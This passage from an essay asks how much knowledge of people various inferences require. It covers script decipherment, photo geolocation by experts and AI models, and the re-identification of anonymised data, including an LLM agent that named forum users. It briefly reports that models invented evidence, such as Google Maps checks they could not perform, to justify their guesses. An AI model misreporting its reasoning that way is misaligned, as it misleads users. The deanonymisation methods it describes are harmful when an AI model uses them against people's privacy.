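By 1948 Kober had placed ten signs in such a grid. Michael Ventris, a British architect interested in the script since his schooldays, extended it to 15 consonants and five vowels. Someone who had a full grid of that size and knew the sounds of 15 well-chosen signs could work out the other 60.

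Kober and Ventris's inference was structural, but it also relied on some knowledge of people. They took for granted that the tablets recorded speech and that scribes wrote the same word in much the same way each time.

Ventris needed outside knowledge to attach sounds to the grid. In 1952 he took one sign to be a plain *a* because it was so common at the start of words. A syllabic script needs plain vowels mainly there, since most vowels inside a word follow a consonant. He took two other signs to be *na* and *ti* because they resembled signs in the Cypriot syllabary, a later script that scholars could already read. The sign in the row of *na* and the column of *ti* then had to be *ni*.

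Ventris also guessed that some of Kober's words were names of Cretan towns, because they appeared in the tablets from Knossos but not in those from Pylos on the Greek mainland. One had four signs, the first being a and the third ni, which suggested a-mi-ni-so, for Amnisos, the port of Knossos. The grid supported this reading, because it already placed the second sign in the same vowel column as ti. Another word ended in the new sign so, and the grid gave its other two signs the same vowel as so, with the middle one in the n row. The word therefore ended in -o-no-so, and Ventris read it as ko-no-so, or Knossos.

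The sound values that gave the place names also gave early Greek words, including those for "boy", "girl" and "so much". The place names alone would not settle which language the script recorded, because newcomers often keep the old names.

Ventris had not expected the language to be Greek. At 18 he had published an article linking it to Etruscan, and he kept that belief until a few weeks before his breakthrough. The belief did less harm than it might have, because he had built the grid from patterns in the tablets rather than from Etruscan words. He expected the Greek readings to lead nowhere even when he first circulated them.

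Evans was misled more seriously. He noticed that two signs beside a drawing of a foal would read po-lo with Cypriot values, and that the Greek for "foal" is *polos*. He dismissed the match because he was sure the rulers of Knossos had not been Greek. The Cypriot script also seemed to rule out Greek, because many Greek words written in it end in the sign se, while the similar sign in Linear B rarely ends a word. It turned out that the Linear B scribes did not write a final s.

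Because these spelling rules let a reader supply missing consonants, critics could reasonably object that he might find Greek in almost anything, much as Graysmith found a message in the Zodiac cipher. The best answer came from a tablet that Carl Blegen had dug up at Pylos in June 1952, which Ventris had not seen when he worked out his values. In 1953 Blegen applied those values to it. The word ti-ri-po-de stood beside a picture of tripods, and words for "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles" stood beside pictures of vessels that fit each description. A wrong set of values would be very unlikely to produce so many matches.

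The four successes can be sorted in the same way as the codebreaking cases:

| Script | Physical knowledge | General knowledge of people | Knowledge of the setting | Records on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Persian | Counting and comparison | Rulers advertise their titles and fathers | Sasanian royal formula; Avestan | Greek accounts of the Persian kings |
| Egyptian | Counting of signs | Scribes write foreign names by sound | Coptic; ovals enclose royal names | Greek versions of the same texts |
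| Ugaritic | Counting of signs | People label objects | Hebrew | The place of discovery; the inscribed axe |
| Linear B | Counting of signs | Speech consists of syllables | Greek; Cypriot sign values; Cretan towns | The pictures on the tablets |

Physical knowledge contributed little beyond counting, and every row includes a language that the scholars could already read. A list of successes cannot prove that knowing such a language was necessary, so we also have to look at languages with no relative that scholars could read.

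### Languages without a known relative

Etruscan, spoken in central Italy before Latin replaced it, is the clearest example. The Etruscans used a form of the Greek alphabet, so scholars can read their texts aloud. About 13,000 inscriptions survive. Most are short, and many give little more than the names of the dead. The longest text, with about 1,200 legible words, is a linen book that someone in Egypt tore into strips to wrap a mummy. The only related languages that most scholars accept are Raetic and Lemnian, which are known from even fewer words.

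Scholars can understand many Etruscan epitaphs because they expect them to give a name, a family and an age. They also learned from gold sheets found at Pyrgi in 1964, which carry similar texts in Etruscan and Phoenician. Much of the linen book remains obscure.

Meroitic was the language of the kingdom of Kush, in what is now Sudan. Francis Griffith worked out its sounds by about 1911, helped by royal names that also appeared in Egyptian. Roughly 2,000 texts survive, but scholars are sure of the meanings of only a small number of words. Claude Rilly, a French linguist, has argued that Meroitic belongs to the same family as Nubian. Even if he is right, Meroitic's living relatives are too distant to explain most of the words.

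Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, has about 1,400 inscriptions with some 7,400 signs. Scholars borrow sound values from similar signs in Linear B, and these yield a few plausible place names, but no known language accounts for the rest. The word ku-ro almost certainly means "total", because it often stands at the end of a list, beside a number equal to the sum of the entries. Scholars could infer this from the arithmetic without knowing a related language, but few other words can be checked this way.

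| Language | Amount of text | Sounds | Useful relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic, when Bauer began | About 50 tablets | Unknown | Hebrew |
| Etruscan | About 13,000 inscriptions | Known | None |
| Meroitic | About 2,000 texts | Known | Distant and disputed |
| Linear A | About 1,400 inscriptions | Partly known | None |

Bauer made progress with a tiny fraction of the text that Etruscan scholars have, and he did not know the sounds of the letters when he started. However, the amounts are not strictly comparable. Scholars learn less from thousands of epitaphs that repeat one formula than from a few long stories, and Linear A might be too small a sample to read even if a related language were known. There is no historical case in which scholars studied the same texts with and without a related language, but computer experiments have made that comparison.

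### Computer decipherment

Snyder and colleagues built one of the first programs to decipher a real ancient language. They gave it 7,386 different Ugaritic words and a vocabulary from the Hebrew Bible that was already divided into stems, prefixes and suffixes. The program looked for cognates, which are words in related languages that descend from the same older word. They designed it to favor solutions in which each Ugaritic letter matched only one or two Hebrew letters.

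The program matched 29 of the 30 letters correctly and found the right Hebrew word for 60.4% of the Ugaritic words that have a Hebrew cognate. Fewer than a third of Ugaritic words have one, so the program correctly matched only about 18% of the whole vocabulary. An older method, which treated Ugaritic as Hebrew in a simple substitution cipher, correctly matched 22 letters and 29% of the cognates.

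A later program needed less help with Hebrew grammar. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, reported 65.9% on the same Ugaritic task. Their program also matched 84.7% of 919 Linear B words to their Greek equivalents. When they gave it a list of only 455 Greek names, about half the Linear B words had no equivalent in the list, and it matched 67.3% of the rest.

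Luo, Cao and Barzilay took their word pairs from an existing Linear B lexicon and set their program to compare the words with Greek. Ventris did not suspect that the language was Greek until near the end of his work, so the program's scores do not mean that a computer could have replaced him.

The program also contained general knowledge of how human languages change, for instance that the sounds in related words usually stay in the same order. When its designers removed that rule, the Ugaritic score fell from 65.9% to zero. When they instead removed the part that encouraged one-to-one matches across the whole vocabulary, the score fell to 8.6%. Removing a component can also disrupt a program's training for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge, so each rule may have contributed less than these drops suggest.

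*Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that history doesn't provide. The researchers had a program compare the same text in Gothic, a Germanic language that scholars can read, with different languages. Proto-Germanic, the reconstructed ancestor of the Germanic languages, is the closest to Gothic, while Old Norse and Old English are more distant. The researchers also varied whether the program received the spaces between Gothic words and the sounds of Gothic letters. The table shows how often the right match was among the program's ten best guesses.

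| Information about Gothic | Proto-Germanic | Old Norse | Old English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spaces and no sounds | 82.0% | 21.3% | 4.6% |
| Sounds only | 86.3% | 59.7% | 49.7% |
| Spaces only | 86.5% | 55.8% | 47.2% |

The Gothic text was about 40,500 words long in every case. When the text had no spaces between words and the sounds were unknown, replacing Proto-Germanic, the closest relative, with Old English cut the score from 82% to less than 5%. Knowing the sounds raised the Old English score to about 50%, so that knowledge could partly replace knowledge of a closer relative. With Proto-Germanic, knowing the sounds made little difference.

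The Proto-Germanic scores are inflated because linguists reconstructed that language partly from Gothic. The researchers also compiled all three vocabularies from words known to have Gothic counterparts, which nobody could have done before Gothic was read. Comparing Old Norse with Old English, which both have their own written records, is therefore safer, and the difference is still large.

A program can also help to find which known language is related to a lost one. Luo, Hartmann and colleagues compared each lost language with several known ones, measuring how much of the text the program could match and with what confidence. The comparison correctly identified the Germanic languages as related to Gothic and the Semitic languages as related to Ugaritic. A decipherer with enough languages to test may therefore not need to know in advance which one is related.

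They then tried Iberian, which people in Spain wrote before the Roman conquest. Scholars know its sounds, partly from coins inscribed in two languages, but cannot understand it. Their database holds 3,466 chunks of surviving text, some containing several words. No language stood out as a relative, though Basque did slightly better than the rest, perhaps because its sounds are similar and a few number words look alike. The program did well at matching Iberian personal names with versions the Romans recorded. When it was given the sounds, the right match was among its ten best guesses 75% of the time. But as with Etruscan tombs, recognising the names did not reveal what the rest of the text meant.

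Neither the old scripts nor these experiments can show whether far more text would make up for the lack of a known related language, because none of them provides millions of words in an unknown language. Theorists have, however, tried to calculate when translation without parallel texts becomes possible.

Researchers have since moved from these programs to large language models, which bring knowledge of many languages. *Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (2025) tests such models on puzzles in rare scripts that people still use, and other researchers disguise the languages in such puzzles to stop models relying on what they have memorised. Linear B is now a poor test because its solution is probably in a language model's training data.

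*Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026) deals with an easier problem, filling gaps in damaged documents. In one experiment, the researchers gave two general-purpose models examples of how words were used in similar documents, because human experts restore a damaged passage by consulting similar texts and considering the scribes' habits.

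## What must one know to place a photograph on the map?

The decipherers of ancient scripts needed a language they could already read. Photographs allow a cleaner test of how much inference depends on background knowledge, because many of them contain shadows or stars, which follow the same physical laws everywhere. They may also contain road signs, buildings and painted lines, which depend on choices people made in each place.

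The Earth's land would fill about 76,000 circles with a radius of 25 km, so identifying the one where a photograph was taken requires about 16 bits of information if all are equally likely. A phone photograph holds millions of bits, but a detail in it helps only a solver who knows where that detail is common and where it is rare, just as Turing's decoded letters helped only an analyst who knew how often English uses each one.

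### Latitude from a shadow

At solar noon, when the sun is highest and shadows are shortest, this rule holds:

sun's elevation = 90° − difference between latitude and solar declination

The solar declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. It varies between about 23.4° north in June and 23.4° south in December, and is zero at the equinoxes.

Suppose a vertical stick 1 m tall casts a 1 m shadow on level ground at noon on an equinox. The two lengths are equal, so the sun's elevation is 45°. The sun is directly over the equator on an equinox, so the stick must be at latitude 45° north or south. An error of 1 cm in the shadow's length shifts the estimated latitude by only about 32 km.

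The solver still lacks several things:

- **The date.** The same shadow at the June solstice would mean about 68° north, as in northern Norway, or 22° south, as in southern Zimbabwe. Without any date, the stick could be anywhere between 22° and 68° in either hemisphere.
- **The hemisphere.** At 45° north the noon shadow points north, and at 45° south it points south. A compass would settle the matter, and so would several pictures taken over a day, because the shadow turns clockwise in the north and anticlockwise in the south.
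- **The longitude.** The 45th parallel is about 28,000 km long. The Earth turns 15° an hour, so a clock set to Greenwich time would show how far east or west the stick is. If noon there came at six in the evening by that clock, after a correction of a few minutes for the time of year, the stick would be at 90° west.
- **The name of the place.** The point at 45° north and 90° west is in Wisconsin, but no amount of astronomy could reveal that name.

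An ordinary photograph is hard to locate from its shadows because it rarely shows whether it was taken at noon, and perspective distorts the shadows' lengths. Checking a claimed location is easier than finding an unknown one. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2018 program that works out the sun's position from a single shadow and compares it with the position implied by the claimed time and place. The program caught 91.5% of falsified photographs.

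### What expert players know

The Swedish programmer Anton Wallén created GeoGuessr, an online game, in 2013. It shows players a scene from Google Street View, a collection of roadside panoramas, and asks them to mark the spot on a map. Trevor Rainbolt, its best-known player, can often identify the location within seconds. In an interview broadcast by the radio station WYSO (2022), he said that a lot of the skill was memorising which countries have which road lines, sign fonts, licence plates and vegetation.

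*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) contains 800 written explanations from three leading players, including the 2025 world champion, covering 500 scenes. The players most often cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards (short roadside posts), followed by vegetation and architecture. In one scene, a player noticed distant snow poles, which are common in the Nordic countries. Faint, long dashes along the edge of the road then pointed to Norway, because Sweden's are short. Someone who did not know how the two countries paint their roads could not have used the dashes to tell Norway from Sweden.

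Some of the players' clues come from Google rather than from the place, and would be useless for a holiday snapshot. Players recognise the camera's quality, know which roads Google has covered, and look for parts of the car that carried the camera. In *Reappearing places*, Berti (2025) mentions a faint tint on the car's roof rack as one such clue, and quotes Rainbolt calling himself an expert "not in geography, but in Google Street View".

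The players also used physical knowledge. They sometimes checked the game's compass to find the hemisphere, presumably by seeing whether the sun was to the north or south.

### PIGEON

A computer can learn similar habits from labelled pictures. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) trained a program on four views from each of 100,000 Street View locations. It divided the world into 2,203 cells, which mostly followed administrative boundaries because road markings and signs tend to change there. The program chose the most likely cells and then refined its guess by comparing the new picture with training pictures from those cells.

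On 5,000 new locations, PIGEON named the right country 92.0% of the time. Its median error was 44.4 km. 40.4% of its guesses fell within 25 km, but only 5.4% fell within 1 km. It also outperformed players in the game's top division and won all six games against Rainbolt.

Haas and colleagues had not taught the program any playing strategies, but in the examples they examined it attended to vegetation, road markings, utility poles and signs, much as professional players do. It was most accurate in densely populated places, with a median error below 10 km in the densest fifth of locations. It was most uncertain about scenes such as forests, tunnels and open water.

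They also trained a version for ordinary photographs, PIGEOTTO, on more than four million pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia. When they tested it on Street View scenes, 92% of which were more than 100 m from any of its Flickr training pictures, the median error was 415 km. Some knowledge of landscapes and countries evidently carried over to unfamiliar places, but not enough to identify the right town.

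### Language models with the text hidden

General-purpose language models that accept images can now locate photographs without special training. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 6,152 street photographs from 396 cities and on 2,929 pictures of American restaurants, parks and other places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 92.4% of the street photographs, with a median error of 4.2 km. OpenAI's o3 had a median error of 8.2 km. The researchers had removed street pictures that lacked signs or other clear clues, which may partly explain why these errors are far smaller than PIGEON's.

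They then examined how much the two models relied on visible writing, including shop names and licence plates:

| Photographs | Model | Median error with text | Median error without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets worldwide | o3 | 3.7 km | 186.9 km |
| Streets worldwide | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6 km | 110.6 km |
| American places | o3 | 192.3 km | 248.7 km |
| American places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.3 km | 167.1 km |

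On the street photographs, the share of cities named correctly also fell by about half, from 46.6% to 24.0% for o3 and from 48.8% to 21.0% for Gemini. The loss was smaller on the American set, which has many indoor pictures. Much of the writing in that set is chain names and common business labels, which could appear almost anywhere in the country.

Li and colleagues call this a masking test, but they also describe it as comparing images with and without text. If they compared different photographs, the ones without text may have been harder for other reasons, such as more of them being rural. Either way, buildings, vehicles and road markings were still visible, so the error of 100 to 200 km doesn't measure how well a model would do without any trace of people.

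Two of their examples show how writing in a photograph can help. Gemini read the exit number and street names on motorway signs near Seattle and placed the photograph within about 600 m of its true location. A photograph of a wooded footpath in Luxembourg had no writing, so o3 had to rely on a green handrail, ivy and a stucco house. It chose a German town about 70 km away.

Hiding one clue may also have little effect if others remain. In *GeoCloak* (2026), a model still correctly placed a photograph of Columbus, Ohio, after the researchers had removed the main clue. They saw this repeatedly but report no measured rate.

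A model's explanation is a less reliable guide to which clues it used. In *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), models asked to place Korean photographs mostly cited buildings, street layout and signs. But Talreja and colleagues found that models often named a place first and then made up evidence for it. Some explanations included checks of Google Maps, which the models could not access.

The three GeoGuessr players in that study named the correct country 90.0%, 96.7% and 97.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88.4% for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the players had the compass and were apparently scored on only 150 of the 500 scenes. Berti reports a rival claim, from a public test called GeoBench, that the later Gemini 3 beats professional players.

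### Well-photographed and poorly photographed places

If these models depend on what they have already seen, they should do worse in places that appear less often in their training data. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analysed the captions in three large collections used to train image models and found that the collections represent world regions very unevenly. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) found that accuracy is uneven too, averaging 48.8% in developed regions and 41.7% in less developed ones on 1,200 Street View images from 43 countries. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites another test in which the gap between the best and worst regions reached 42%.

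*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found the smallest distance errors in Europe. The models were less precise in Africa and South America, but they generally chose the correct part of the world.

These gaps are only indirect evidence of missing knowledge, because regions also differ in how many signs and distinctive buildings appear in photographs. The mistakes are better evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro often answered São Paulo for photographs from elsewhere in Brazil. It had recognised the country but could not distinguish its cities, so it defaulted to a famous one.

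Zhang and Wang saw something similar when they gave five models a true but rough hint, such as the name of a landmark a few kilometres away. When the picture was illegible, the models repeated the hint, so the median error equalled the distance to the landmark. When it was legible, the median error was between 24% and 69% of that distance.

### The hunt for a flag

In March 2017, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, located a flag from little more than a video of the sky. The flag was part of the actor Shia LaBeouf's protest against Donald Trump. According to Know Your Meme's *He Will Not Divide Us*, the organisers moved their livestream to a secret location on 8 March and pointed the camera up at a flag with that slogan on it. Someone took the flag down the next day.

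The hunters relied on more than astronomy and plane-spotting, which often get the credit. Complex (2017) reports that they began with a photograph a fan had posted of herself with LaBeouf at a diner in Greeneville, Tennessee. They then compared aircraft trails in the video with public flight data. Finally, a user who lived nearby drove around the area sounding his horn until the others heard it on the livestream. TheBlaze (2017), a conservative outlet, adds that they used the constellations to narrow the search.

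The sky's contribution is uncertain. A news article archived by News Sniffer called the diner photograph perhaps the most telling clue, and quoted a Reddit user who doubted that the stars and trails had helped at all. All these accounts draw on posts by anonymous people who had reason to make the feat sound clever.

In principle the stars could have given a latitude, though a one-degree error would have moved the estimate by 111 km. The aircraft trails were useful only because somebody had recorded where each plane flew. The horn served the same purpose as the false report of a water shortage at Midway. It gave the hunters a clear answer, but only after they had narrowed the search to an area one person could drive around.

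| Case | Physical knowledge | General knowledge of people | Knowledge of the setting | Records on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon shadow | The sun's path; the Earth's rotation | None | None | Date and time of the picture |
| GeoGuessr | Position of the sun | People mark roads and put up signs | Scripts, road lines, bollards, plates; Google's cameras | Maps; earlier pictures of the area |
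| Flag hunt | Positions of the stars; how far sound carries | Fans post pictures of celebrities | Websites that track flights | The diner photograph; flight data |

### What is left without knowledge of people

Someone who knew nothing about people could still find coordinates from the sun or stars, given the date, a clock set to the time at a known place and a clear view of the sky, but few photographs come with all of these.

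A photograph can also be placed by its terrain. In 1906 Frederick Cook claimed to have made the first ascent of Denali in Alaska and offered a photograph that he said showed the summit. Talreja and colleagues recount that investigators later matched it to a different mountain, which helped to discredit him. Recognising a mountain requires a record of what it looks like, which cannot be derived from the laws of physics, but it doesn't require knowledge of human habits.

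Plants give a less precise location. PIGEOTTO placed a close-up of leaves within 671 km of where it was taken, which is roughly enough to suggest a region. Even inferring location from plants may involve some knowledge of people, because farmers and foresters have carried plants around the world. Eucalyptus trees are native mainly to Australia but now cover large areas of Portugal and Brazil.

PIGEON could also identify the climate zone of a Street View scene about 75% of the time, but it may have recognised the country from its road markings and inferred the climate from that. Researchers would have to hide every road, building and sign to measure how well a model does without knowledge of human-made things, but the tests described here hid at most the writing.

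## What must one know to put a name to anonymous data?

Removing names from a dataset often leaves rows that each fit only one person. An investigator can find such a row with little more than counting, but naming the person requires auxiliary data, meaning an outside dataset that contains the person's name and can be linked to the anonymous records.

### Thirty-three bits

The world has about 8 billion people. A fact that is true of half of them halves the number of candidates, so it provides one bit. Singling out one person therefore takes

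log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 32.9 bits

After 32 halvings about two people are left, and after 33 fewer than one.

Rarer facts provide more bits. According to 2007 figures from EFF, a digital rights group, knowing that someone lives in Moscow provides 9.3 bits, while knowing that they live in a particular Beverly Hills ZIP code (an American postcode) provides 18.2, and in a Louisville ZIP code with only 452 residents, 23.8. These amounts add up only if the facts are independent. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Those Prying Eyes* includes this condition in its version of the 33-bit rule. For example, someone who already knows that a woman lives in Beverly Hills learns nothing from hearing that she lives in California.

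*33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticized campaigners for overusing the 33-bit figure to argue that virtually all information is personal. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures only how much information would single a person out. Hayes (2014), a science writer, learned from a website that he was probably the only man with his birth date in his ZIP code. A stranger who knew his sex, birth date and ZIP code would still have to find a list that matched them to his name.

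Checking whether a row is unique requires no knowledge of people. A program could do it even if the table's column headings were replaced with numbers.

### Postcode, birth date and sex

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 US census that ZIP code, date of birth and sex were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million). The share was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

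Her census tables showed only how many people of each age group lived in a ZIP code, so she used a threshold. People aged 19 to 24 have 365 × 6 × 2 = 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex. She counted all the residents of that age in a ZIP code as unique if there were 4,380 or fewer, and none of them if there were more.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He assumed that births are spread evenly over the year and calculated how many people would share a birth date by chance. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, though he suspected that the census tables were partly responsible. Her threshold may be another reason. If 4,380 people are distributed at random among 4,380 combinations, only about 37% have a combination to themselves, yet her rule counts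 them all as unique. In larger groups, the rule counts nobody as unique, although some people are.

Both estimates may seem low beside the number of bits because people are not spread evenly over ages and places. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, puts the three facts at 29.7 bits, and singling out one American takes between 28 and 29. Golle found, for example, that a 19-year-old woman in one ZIP code of College Station, a Texas university town, shared her age, sex and ZIP code with 3,744 others. Using only the year of birth instead of the full date also cuts the unique share of the population from 63% to 0.2%.

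Sweeney's outside dataset was the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she bought for $20. It gave the names, addresses, ZIP codes, birth dates and sex of 54,805 voters. Hospital records that states collected and often shared also gave each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex, along with a diagnosis. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from her laboratory, linking records in this way let her identify the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. Without the voter list or something like it, she could have shown that a hospital record was probably unique but not whose it was.

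The list also narrowed the search to 54,805 people. Picking out one of them takes about 16 bits, so knowing that the target was a Cambridge voter already supplied about 17 of the 33 bits needed.

In a later test, Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had published their genetic data without their names. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 of the profiles the team examined gave a ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team put names to 241 of these, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. The 42% is well below either estimate of how many Americans are unique, as one would expect if public records leave many people out.

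### Film ratings

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Singling out one subscriber's record takes about 19 bits of information.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) tested whether a program could find a random subscriber's record from a few of its film ratings, with errors added. Eight ratings were enough for 99% of records, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Without any dates, six correct ratings out of eight identified 84% of subscribers if the films were outside the 500 most rated.

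The program scored each record by how well it fitted the known ratings, giving more weight to films that few subscribers had rated. It reported a match only if the best score was well above the second best. It could calculate all of this from the table, and would have worked equally well if every film title had been replaced by a code number.

Their mathematical analysis explains why so few facts are enough. Suppose that a wrong record has a probability of at most q of fitting each fact chosen at random from the target's record. Among N records, m facts then leave, on average, at most

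N × qᵐ

wrong ones. If q is one half, 26 facts reduce the expected number of wrong Netflix records to less than 0.01, and a dataset twice as large would need only one more fact. The real program needed far fewer than 26 because most subscribers have rated only a tiny fraction of the films, so a wrong record rarely fits even one dated rating.

These tests measured uniqueness, because the known ratings came from the Netflix data themselves. To identify subscribers, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often use their real names. They tried only a few dozen IMDb users, because the site's terms restricted automated collection, and found two matches. In one case the best-matching Netflix record scored 28 standard deviations above the next best, and in the other 15. For nearly all the other users the gap was no more than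 two. The researchers could not independently confirm the two matches, but gaps as large as theirs are very unlikely to arise by chance.

Without IMDb, the Netflix data would have been only the viewing histories of unnamed subscribers. The outside information need not come from a database, since a conversation about films with a colleague could have been enough to identify that colleague's history.

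Knowledge of people became useful after a record had been matched. Narayanan and Shmatikov guessed one user's politics from the user's strong opinions of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary about Noam Chomsky. A program that knew the films only by number could have found that user's record, but it would have had no reason to connect the ratings with politics.

### Places and times

Phone companies record which antenna a phone uses, and so roughly where its owner is. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of such data on 1.5 million people. When the data gave locations hourly, four pairs of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people.

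Blurring the data helped little. According to de Montjoye and colleagues, uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues report a similar result in *Unique in the shopping mall*, where four points singled out 90% of 1.1 million people in three months of credit-card records. The share varies between populations. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, China, and that further points raised this only to about 80%.

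The 2013 study used no outside dataset and named nobody. An attacker would have to learn the four points from somewhere else, for example by seeing the target in four places or reading dated posts about them. Photographs supplied this information for some New York taxi passengers. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts that pictures of celebrities often showed the cab's number, which let people find the trip in a published dataset. The dataset alone did not identify the passengers.

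Predicting how unique people would be in data nobody has collected yet is a different task that does require facts about people. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* describes a model that generates artificial location histories from statistics such as how many records people produce and at what hours.

### Language models

Netflix ratings and phone records are stored in columns that a program can compare. Most online writing isn't, so matching it used to take a skilled investigator many hours. In 2023 Staab and colleagues showed that large language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts with high accuracy, though these inferences did not include the writer's name.

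In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent that could search the web could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their own names. The researchers removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a description of each user. It correctly named 226 users (67%) and gave the wrong name for 25.

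The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic, an AI company, had published after removing some identifying details. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of these names correct, but could check them only by hand. An earlier researcher had made similar matches by linking the scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers.

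Because the agent searched the web, it was hard to tell how much of its success came from the language model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues ran three further tests without web search, each with a fixed pool of candidates. The table gives recall, which is the share of the people the program was looking for that it correctly identified. The program answered only when it was confident enough to reach 99% precision, meaning that 99% of its answers were right. The older method adapts the Netflix attack.

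| Task | People to match | Candidate pool | Recall with language models | Recall with older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users' earlier posts to their later ones | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Near 0% |

A separate LinkedIn experiment with the same pool and precision gave 33.0% rather than 45.1%, so the exact figures depend on the set-up. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68.3% to 55.2% when the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts. Lermen and colleagues extend this trend to estimate recall of about 45% for a million accounts, a pool size nobody has tested.

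The film test was much harder because the profiles contained only opinions on films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. Better reasoning did not remove the need for enough facts, but it did help. At 99% precision, the same model found twice as many users when set to reason at length as when set to reason briefly.

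The language models' advantage came partly from what they already knew about people and places. In the LinkedIn test, the older method could use only a list of 332 possible attributes for each user, such as cities, employers and programming languages. A language model can use clues that nobody thought to list. Someone who writes "arvo" for "afternoon" is probably Australian, and a complaint about a particular bridge may reveal a town to a reader who knows where the bridge is. Road markings in a photograph can similarly reveal its location to a viewer who recognizes them.

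Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals, and that the main change is the cost. Their web agent cost $1 to $4 per profile. The model can already interpret dialect, jargon and local references, so nobody has to prepare tables of them by hand. But the model still needs a source that contains the name, such as a LinkedIn profile or a published paper.

That source might be the model's own training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts but not on LinkedIn profiles. The gain from longer reasoning suggests that memory alone does not explain the results. They also cite Nyffenegger and colleagues, who found that language models could often identify people in Wikipedia articles with the names removed but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Well-known people are easier to recognise, and the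 models may have been trained on the Wikipedia articles.

The recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had chosen to link their accounts to their names, so they may have written more freely about themselves. The Reddit tests split one account in two, and a person's posts under one name probably resemble each other more than posts under two. Every person in the table's three tests also had a true match in the pool. The researchers calculated that if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, recall at 90% precision would fall to about 9%.

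### What the attackers knew

| Case | Physical knowledge | General knowledge of people | Knowledge of the setting | Records on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Counting | A birth date stays the same for life | Which records are public | The voter list |
| Netflix ratings | Statistics | People express similar tastes in different places | IMDb covers many of the same films | Public IMDb ratings |
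| Phone locations | Counting | None to find unique traces | None to find unique traces | Four known places and times, and whose they are |
| Online posts | Statistics | People mention their work and homes | Dialect, jargon, employers, places | LinkedIn profiles; published papers |

An attacker with good enough records on the target can do without most of the other knowledge. Narayanan and Shmatikov also showed, as Lermen and colleagues recount, that the pattern of connections between users can be enough to match users across two social networks. A program could compare these patterns with no information about what a friend is, but it could name the users only if one of the networks included their names.

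## Which feats needed little knowledge of people?

A program needs no information about what a film is to find a unique record in the Netflix data. Other solvers have gone further, working out the design of an unseen machine, the energy of a bomb or a country's tank production from little more than patterns and numbers. These feats are the best evidence that a reasoner can succeed without knowing much about people, but in each case people had supplied something essential.

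### The Lorenz cipher

From 1941 the German army sent long radio messages by teleprinter and enciphered them with a machine called the Lorenz SZ 40. Rejewski had a commercial Enigma and stolen papers to work from, but Tiltman says in *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution* that the British solved the Lorenz without any such outside information.

A teleprinter represents each character by five signals, each on (1) or off (0). The machine added a key character to every character of the message, one signal at a time, with equal signals giving 0 and different signals giving 1. For example, P is 01101, and adding the key character 00011 turns it into 01110, which is C. Adding the same key character again turns C back into P.

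If an operator sends two messages with the same key, adding the two ciphertexts cancels it:

(message 1 + key) + (message 2 + key) = message 1 + message 2

A codebreaker can then guess a word in one message and see what it implies about the other. Tutte gives an English example in *FISH and I*. If LONDON in the first message produces IMPENE in the second, the codebreaker can try IMPENETRABILITY there. This reveals nine more letters of the first message, THOUARTTH, which suggest how it continues.

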